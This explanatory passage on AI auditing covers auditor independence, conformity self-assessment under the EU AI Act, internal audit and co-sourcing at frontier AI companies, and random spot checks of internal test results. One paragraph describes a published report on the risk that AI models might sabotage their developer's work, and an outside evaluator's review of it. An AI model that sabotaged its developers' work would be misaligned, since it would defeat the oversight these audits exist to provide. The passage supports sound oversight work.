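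Critics object that the accord does not define independence. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or dismiss an auditor after an unwelcome report, and still claim to have complied. An internal monitoring team could likewise report to the executive whose work it monitors. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the arrangement, and Rugaber and colleagues report that he planned to name someone to oversee it. The committee and the overseer could settle the matter by publishing a few rules on who appoints, pays and may dismiss each auditor. From 2028, signatories covered by Illinois's law will have to meet its rules on financial interests in any case.

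### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it lets providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In some cases, a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, must do the assessment.

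The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them through amendments known as the digital omnibus.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as identifying people by their faces | The provider, if it fully applies recognised European standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
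| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's law prescribes, often a notified body for riskier products | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider, though the European Commission can run its own evaluations | Duties since 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

In a self-assessment, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The act does not require separate staff for this work, so an engineer who built the system could also assess it. But the provider must keep the documentation for the authorities, who can examine it later and impose fines, so a careful provider has good reason to use separate staff anyway.

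Many leading developers of general-purpose models have signed a code of practice that goes further. Gomez, Buick and colleagues explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that the code's eighth commitment requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company can give this job to employees or outsiders.

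The cities' classifier would probably not count as high-risk, because it sorts suggestions and does not decide who receives a benefit or service. If so, the cities would not need a self-assessment or a notified body, and any audit would be voluntary.

### Internal tests with outside checks

Internal teams have an advantage in speed. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between yearly audits. An internal team can do a limited review in six to eight weeks, or watch the training as it happens. It also remembers last year's problems and can check whether anyone fixed them. Because its members already work inside the company's security systems, the company can show them material it would hesitate to send to an outside firm.

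The main disadvantages of using an internal team are career pressure and secrecy. Better reporting lines help with career pressure, as the compliance officer example showed, but not with secrecy, because the board can choose not to publish even an excellent report.

Gomez and colleagues compare staffing internal audit with employees, with an outside firm, or with a mixture of the two, which they call co-sourcing. They think co-sourcing offers the best balance. A head of internal audit on the company's staff plans the work and sees the most sensitive material, while outside specialists help with subjects such as cybersecurity. The arrangement can also change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

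Adding outsiders to the team improves its skills but does not by itself tell the public anything. Anthropic went further in 2025 by publishing its own report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. It also published two reviews of the report, one by a separate internal team and one by METR, the outside evaluator that later investigated OpenAI's agents. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. METR could therefore judge whether the argument was coherent, but had to trust Anthropic about many of the facts.

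Repeating a random sample of the internal checks would test the facts too. Suppose an internal team checks all 40 of a company's training runs in a year, and an outside auditor then chooses eight at random and repeats the checks. If the team wrongly passed one run, the auditor has a 20 per cent chance of examining it. If it wrongly passed three, the chance of examining at least one rises to about 50 per cent. As with replay, the internal team must submit all its results before the auditor draws the sample. The auditor also needs the right to publish how many results it could not confirm.

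This is the back-checking system from Gujarat, with employees in place of the hired auditors. It costs the company a fifth as much as a second full audit. It also gives honest internal auditors some protection, because an employee under pressure to pass a faulty run can answer that an outsider may well repeat the check.

The five cities already have most of what they would need. In many German states, municipal law frees a city's audit office from the mayor's instructions during an audit, so the office is closer to the third line than to a compliance team. Each office could do the replay and the spot check of letters in its own city. The university group could then repeat the work in one city chosen at random and check the aggregator.
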